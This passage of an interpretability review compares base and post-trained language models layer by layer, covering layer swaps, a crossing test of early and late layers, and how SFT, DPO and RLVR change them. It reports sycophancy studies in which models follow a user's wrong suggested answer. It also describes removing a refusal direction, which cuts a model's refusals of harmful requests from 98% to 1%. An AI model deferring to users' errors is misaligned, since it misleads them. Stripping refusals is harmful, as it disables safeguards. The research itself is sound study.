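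Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found the opposite location when they compared states directly. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, they also used CKA, but compared each base model with its own fine-tuned version instead of with single-task copies. In OLMo 2 32B, the similarity stayed above 0.98 until about layer 56 of 64, then fell to roughly 0.94. The states therefore differ most in the last layers, though they are still very similar there by this measure.

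The same researchers swapped whole layers between the base and fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 13B. Replacing the last fifth of the layers lowered MMLU accuracy by only 0.002, consistent with the small change in Gemma. In that model, the layers that training altered most made almost no difference to which exam answer it chose.

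## Which training changes the late layers, and what they depend on

Swapping parts between a base model and its instruction-tuned version can show that post-training changed the late layers. It leaves open whether the new late layers work by themselves or need states that only the retrained earlier layers produce. It also can't show which stage of post-training changed the late layers, because most released models have gone through several.

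### Crossing early and late layers

In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou cuts a base model and its instruction-tuned version at the same layer, about 60% of the way through the stack, and joins each early part to each late part. This gives the two original models and two hybrids. The early part supplies the residual stream at every position, and the late part continues from there. All four models use the instruction-tuned model's final normalisation and unembedding, so the output matrices can't cause any differences between them.

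To find a suitable pair of tokens, Zhou lets both models continue the same prompt, each choosing its most probable token, until they first disagree. The margin is the logit of the instruction-tuned model's token minus the logit of the base model's token. The test then asks how much this margin rises when the instruction-tuned late layers replace the base model's:

- effect after base states = margin(base early, tuned late) − margin(base early, base late)
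- effect after tuned states = margin(tuned early, tuned late) − margin(tuned early, base late)
- dependence on earlier layers = effect after tuned states − effect after base states

A dependence of zero means that the new late layers add as much to the margin when they receive the base model's states as when they receive their own model's states. Zhou ran the test on five pairs of models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, using 600 prompts. Half of the prompts were conversational, a quarter asked for a particular format, and a quarter concerned safety.

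On average, the replacement adds 0.759 logits after base states and 2.439 after tuned states, so the dependence, which is the difference between the two, is 1.680. These increases multiply the odds of the instruction-tuned model's token against the base model's by about 2.1 and 11.5, respectively. Slightly less than a third of the late effect remains without the retrained earlier layers. The dependence is positive in all five pairs, from 1.253 in Llama 3.1 8B to 2.534 in Mistral 7B.

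When the new late layers receive base states, they change the top token in 48.6% of cases but put the instruction-tuned model's token first in only 22.3%. More than half of the changes lead to some other token. The late layers seem to move the output away from the base model's choice but to lack enough information to reach the instruction-tuned model's token.

The conclusion changes little with where the late layers are taken to begin. The dependence is 1.667 when they begin at 40% of the depth, 1.146 when they begin at 80%, and 0.340 when only the last layer counts as late. Some decline is expected, since a shorter late part has a smaller effect to lose. The choice of token matters more. At disagreements picked at random from later in the text, the dependence was only 56% as large as at the first disagreement, and the test excludes positions where the models agree.

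The test's averages also combine answer selection with output formatting. The two tokens may be rival answers, or they may be different ways to open a response, such as "Sure" and "The". Many of the disagreements probably concern form, since so many of the prompts are conversational or format prompts.

### Seven descendants of one base model

Zhou also applied the test to seven models that different developers had trained from Llama 3.1 8B, using the same 1,400 prompts for each model and placing the cut at layer 19 of 32.

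| Descendant of Llama 3.1 8B | Dependence on earlier layers (logits) |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.535 |
| Tulu SFT | +0.458 |
| R1-Distill | +1.391 |
| Meta Instruct | +1.570 |
| Hermes-3 | +1.646 |
| Tulu DPO | +1.732 |
| Tulu Final | +2.202 |

OpenMath2, which was fine-tuned on maths with supervised learning, is the exception. Its late layers have certainly learned something, because on maths prompts they raise the margin by 3.430 logits when given the base model's states and by 3.275 when given OpenMath2's own. A large change to the late layers can therefore work almost entirely without the changes to earlier layers. The base model's states probably already contain what these late layers need to do maths, whereas the other descendants' late layers need something those states lack.

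Further training alone doesn't seem to be enough to create the dependence. Zhou continued the base model's pretraining on code in one copy and on biomedical text in another. Measured on the common prompts, the dependence was −0.002 for the code copy and +0.018 for the biomedical copy. These are mild controls, since the extra training improved prediction of new text in each field by less than 5%. The biomedical copy also reached +0.283 on biomedical prompts, so prompts from the field of the extra training can reveal a dependence that a general set misses.

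The three Tulu models are successive checkpoints from one training pipeline, taken after SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR differs from RLHF because its reward comes from checking the answer, for instance against the known solution to a maths problem. The dependence rises at each checkpoint, with the largest increase, 1.274 logits, after DPO.

Zhou warns against crediting that step to DPO, because the DPO checkpoint inherits everything SFT did, and DPO may only have strengthened a division of work that SFT had begun. The test also chooses tokens separately for each descendant, at the point where that descendant first departs from the base model, so the three figures come from partly different positions and tokens. OpenMath2 and Tulu SFT give another reason for caution, since both result from supervised fine-tuning but their figures have opposite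 signs.

### The same formats, requested in two ways

Released models differ in too many ways to show what creates the dependence, so Zhou trained new ones that differ in only one way, starting from the base versions of Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each training example was a short problem whose answer had to be written in plain text, JSON, or XML, or spelled backwards.

One group of models learned from instructions in ordinary words, while the other learned from invented codes such as "::DAX::", each of which always stood for the same format. The problems, required replies and number of training steps were identical. Both groups used the requested format in at least 99.8% of new cases.

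Zhou then ran the four-cell test on the first token of the reply, with three training runs for each base model and type of request. The table gives the dependence on earlier layers, measured in logits.

| Base model and run | Ordinary words | Invented codes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, first | +0.83 | +3.88 | +3.05 |
| Qwen3-4B, second | +0.37 | +9.87 | +9.50 |
| Qwen3-4B, third | +1.58 | +5.71 | +4.13 |
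| Llama 3.1 8B, first | −4.55 | −2.45 | +2.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second | −6.22 | −2.50 | +3.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, third | −3.82 | +2.91 | +6.73 |

The codes increased the dependence in all six comparisons, by an average of 5.56 logits in Qwen and 4.18 in Llama. Models that produce the same outputs can therefore divide the computation differently between early and late layers. The size of the increase is uncertain because it varies threefold between runs of the same model. In two of the three Llama runs, the dependence stayed negative even with codes, so the late layers still had a larger effect after base states than after their own.

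The shift may go in this direction because a base model has seen many requests for JSON, and its early layers presumably represent such a request in a form that new late layers can use. The base model has never seen "::DAX::", so the fine-tuned model has to learn what the code means. If its early layers do part of the interpretation, that part is missing when the late layers receive hidden states from the base model. Zhou offers a similar interpretation without claiming that it holds for every new skill.

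One choice in the analysis came after the first results. The margin compares the required token with a rival, and Zhou originally took the base model's strongest alternative under each prompt. That alternative was the same for both types of request in only 2 of 468 cases, so the two groups were being compared on different margins. Zhou replaced it with a rival from a neutral prompt, which is a sensible correction. Without any rival, using the required token's logit alone, the shift is 4.13 in Llama but only 2.15 in Qwen, with an interval from 0.06 to 5.05. (A single logit has its own weakness, because it can rise together with all the others.)

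This is the most controlled evidence on output formatting in these studies, but it isn't purely about format. The averages combine JSON and XML, where the first token opens a structure that is the same for every problem, with plain and reversed answers, where the first token is already part of the answer. They still suggest caution about the experiments that place a format decision, such as the choice between a brace and a code fence, in the last few layers. A format may become visible late and respond to late interventions even if the late layers rely on earlier ones to interpret the request.

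### Late heads that hardly changed

In the sycophancy study by Chen and colleagues, instruction tuning strengthened the early heads that carry the user's opinion but hardly changed the late heads that retrieve the answer. The comparison covers every head in Llama 3.1 8B and treats layers 0 to 16 as early and 17 to 31 as late. Chen and colleagues scored each head by how much patching it changed the margin between two answer letters.

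The researchers fitted a line that predicts the instruction-tuned model's scores from the base model's. A slope of 1 means that the two models' scores are the same on average.

| | Late heads | Early heads |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 1.01 | 1.33 |
| Correlation between the two models | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Heads among the ten strongest in both models | 9 | 7 |
| Average score of the ten strongest, base model | 0.117 | 0.051 |
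| Average score of the ten strongest, instruction-tuned model | 0.118 | 0.116 |

The early heads' scores more than double in the last two rows, but this may overstate the change because these ten heads are the strongest in the instruction-tuned model, and some may rank that high partly by chance. The slope for all early heads suggests a smaller increase of about a third, although random error in the base model's scores would make that figure too low. Some of the difference could also come from the chat template, which only the instruction-tuned model received.

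Chen and colleagues also tested what the early heads pass on. They copied head outputs from one trivia question into an unrelated one and measured how much this raised the wrong answer that the user had suggested in the first question. Outputs from late heads raised it about five times as much as outputs from early heads, so the early heads seem to carry mainly a pointer to something in their own prompt, which later heads have to look up. If instruction tuning strengthens that pointer, the late heads will retrieve the user's wrong answer more often even if they themselves don't change.

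*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) reached a compatible result by copying weights. (This Gupta is not the first author of *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*) The paper studied several kinds of misleading cue in multiple-choice prompts, including a user's suggestion and a false earlier answer attributed to the model. The researchers identified the heads most responsible for following such cues, then replaced those heads' query and output weights in an instruction-tuned model with the base model's. These weights help determine where a head attends and what it writes to the residual stream. The model followed the cues about as often as before, so the change in behaviour from instruction tuning must come mostly from elsewhere, such as the states these heads receive.

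### Changed MLPs beside unchanged heads

Post-training could have changed the late MLPs but left the late attention heads stable. This would reconcile Chen and colleagues' results with Zhou's earlier exchanges, in which late MLPs from the other model shifted the convergence gap. Chen and colleagues scored only heads, and Zhou's exchanges left the heads in place.

The two measures also respond differently to a late MLP that raises all the answer letters about equally, like the one in Olmo's layer 29. Such an MLP hardly affects the letter margin that Chen and colleagues measure, but it can lift "A" above "The", which adds to Zhou's convergence gap at earlier layers. The prompts make this difference larger, because Chen and colleagues end theirs with an opening bracket, which leaves little formatting to do, while Zhou averages the gap over whole replies.

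On this account, late heads retrieve the answer much as they did in the base model, and retrained late MLPs mainly change the answer's form and the model's confidence. This fits the Gemma experiment, where substituting the base model's late MLPs damaged the assistant style far more than MMLU accuracy. A direct test would swap the late MLPs between the base and tuned models on prompts like those of Chen and colleagues and measure both margins. The head scores need the same check because they are shares of a total, which would stay the same even if post-training doubled every contribution to the margin.

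### Knowledge, truthfulness, refusal and confidence

In a broader comparison, Du and colleagues also find that post-training keeps much of what a base model has learned. They first tested factual knowledge with pairs of statements that differ only in the subject, such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and the same sentence about Paris. They copied states from the true statement into the false one, one token and layer at a time, and mapped where this moved the model's answer towards "TRUE".

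The maps for base and instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B correlate at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. The method sets every value in the lower half of the range to zero, so it could miss small differences, but the most important places are clearly the same in both models.

The researchers also copied states between the base and post-trained models. Base states nearly always worked in the post-trained model, whereas post-trained states often failed in the base model. Post-training therefore seems to add new ways of representing facts while leaving the later layers able to use the old ones. In the four-cell test, however, the new late layers lose most of their effect when they receive base states. That test examines tokens on which the two models disagree, while the copying experiment uses judgments about whether a simple fact is true. Base states may contain the facts that the late layers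 need but lack the signals that make them produce an assistant-like reply.

Du and colleagues found a similar contrast between truthfulness and refusal. For truthfulness, they computed a direction by subtracting the average state for false statements from the average state for true ones. A classifier using the base model's direction sorted the instruction-tuned model's states for statements about cities into true and false with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 94.7% for the instruction-tuned model's own direction.

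The researchers obtained the refusal direction in the same way, from harmful and harmless requests, but it did not transfer from the base model to the instruction-tuned model. Removing the instruction-tuned model's own direction reduced its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction reduced them only to 95%. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I can't" or "I am sorry", so the result partly reflects how replies begin. Post-training seems to have changed what controls those openings more than it changed how the model represents truth.

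The refusal results also include Tulu SFT, a model whose only post-training was SFT. It refused 99% of the harmful requests, while its base model refused 21%, so RLHF isn't necessary for this behaviour. Tulu SFT's refusal direction was partly effective in Meta's instruction-tuned model, where removing it cut refusals to 36%. That figure doesn't measure what later training stages add, because Meta built its model from the same base model, not from Tulu SFT.

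Du and colleagues concluded that entropy neurons can't explain the differences in confidence because they found largely the same neurons, with similar weights, before and after post-training. But they identified these neurons from the weights alone. The neurons could still be more or less active after post-training if their inputs from earlier layers change.

### A middle layer in a small Llama

*Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) argues that human preferences affect a model mainly through a few middle layers. Chaudhury swapped states between the base and instruction-tuned versions of the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B, one layer at a time. For each of 80 pairs of replies, he measured the log-probability of the reply people had preferred minus that of the one they had rejected. Instruction-tuned states raised this difference in the base model most around layer 8, and had little effect in early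 and late layers.

The small effect in late layers is odd. If the exchange replaces the whole residual stream, as the description suggests, the final exchange should make the base model's output nearly match the instruction-tuned model's. A much larger effect at layer 8 would then mean that the hybrid prefers the chosen replies more strongly than the instruction-tuned model does. The peak would then partly reflect how a hybrid behaves rather than where either model stores its preferences.

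A second analysis in the study used a regression that drops all but the most informative layers, and it kept only layer 8. Chaudhury takes this as confirmation, but the coefficient is negative (−0.18), so a larger difference between the two models' states at that layer was associated with a smaller gain in preference.

The study can't isolate preference training either, because its charts label the tuned model "DPO" while the text describes it as supervised fine-tuned. At most, the study supports the conclusion that middle-layer states can influence which of two replies a small model gives the higher probability, which agrees with the dependence Zhou measured.

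### SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning

Zhao and colleagues offer the clearest evidence on SFT because they chose models that had not gone through DPO or RLHF. Besides the drop in similarity in the last layers of OLMo 2 32B, they found that the attention weights changed most in the top layers. SFT alone can therefore change the late layers, so a change there does not show that a model went through RLHF. Their measure of weight change leaves out the MLP weights, which were the ones that mattered in Zhou's exchanges.

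The layers that change most during SFT may not be the best ones to train. On GSM8K, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned only the middle layers with LoRA and reached 37.5% accuracy, compared with 28% for LoRA on all layers. Training only the top fifth or the bottom fifth of the layers made results worse.

DPO may spread its changes more evenly across layers. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied how DPO makes a model less toxic and found minimal changes distributed across all layers. It contrasts this with work by Jain and colleagues (2023), in which ordinary fine-tuning on artificial tasks added "wrappers" in the late layers. It conjectures that the difference arises because RLHF methods commonly penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point, as measured by the KL divergence, while ordinary fine-tuning does not. The two experiments also differ in other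 ways. Changes across all layers would fit the results from the Tulu series, where late layers depended more on earlier ones after DPO.

The relative effects of SFT and DPO on the output vary even within one model family. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures the branching factor, roughly the number of next tokens among which a model effectively chooses. On a story-writing task, SFT reduced it by 42.3% in OLMo 2 7B, and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13B model, DPO reduced it more (25.6%) than SFT did (14.9%). In a separate pipeline that included PPO, an algorithm widely used for RLHF, the branching factor fell from 2.35 after SFT to 2.17 with DPO and 2.19 with PPO. These figures don't show which layers changed. But since a more concentrated output can widen the convergence gap by itself, either stage could contribute to the delay in instruction-tuned models.

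Gupta and colleagues come closest to separating the training stages by layer. They measured how much a misleading cue raises the probability of the wrong option in DPO checkpoints and in the final checkpoints trained from them with RLVR. The cue's effect was larger after RLVR in 12 of 13 tests on Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 models. The exception was the 70B Tulu model, where RLVR had changed the weights 45 times less than in the 8B version.

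To find where this change arises, the researchers swapped attention patterns, the weights that heads assign to earlier positions, between checkpoints. Each checkpoint processed a prompt with its own parameters, but six middle layers used the patterns the other checkpoint had produced on the same prompt. These were layers 10 to 15 of 32 in Tulu 3 8B and layers 12 to 17 of 32 in OLMo 2 7B. When the cue was a suggested answer, the swap moved each checkpoint 61% to 73% of the way to the other's level.

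The result is less specific to the middle layers in Tulu than in OLMo. The researchers had decided in advance that the middle layers should have more than twice the effect of any control set, but in Tulu they did not reach that threshold. Random sets of layers that included layer 17 moved 63% to 74% of the difference. Layer 17 is also where Chen and colleagues saw answer retrieval begin in Meta's model, which has the same base model as Tulu. In new controls that avoided layer 17 and the other layers involved, all 20 random sets in each model moved less than 30% of the difference.

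The last training stage thus seems to affect how strongly these models follow a cue mainly by changing attention in the middle layers and at the start of answer retrieval, well before the last few layers. The exchanged patterns also depend on the states that reach those layers, so part of the change may begin earlier. The comparison doesn't include a copy trained with more SFT or DPO instead of RLVR, so it can't show that reinforcement learning was needed.

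SFT appears to play a different role. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without misleading cues. In chat format, the model then followed misleading cues at least as often as Tulu SFT, which was trained on 939,000 examples. The two models are not equivalent, since without a cue the new model answered 48% to 54% of questions correctly, compared with 73% for Tulu SFT. Even so, a little SFT was enough to bring existing heads into use in a chat, and RLVR later strengthened their effect.

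None of these layer-by-layer comparisons includes a model before and after RLHF in the strict sense, with a reward model trained on human preferences. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) has a design that could help researchers make that comparison. It trains models along five paths: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO (a reinforcement learning method), and SFT then both, in either order. SFT always comes first because it teaches the model to give an option number where the answer belongs, which the later stages require. If researchers added an RLHF path, they could run the four-cell test on every resulting model with the same token pairs and compare how each method changes the late layers from the same starting point.
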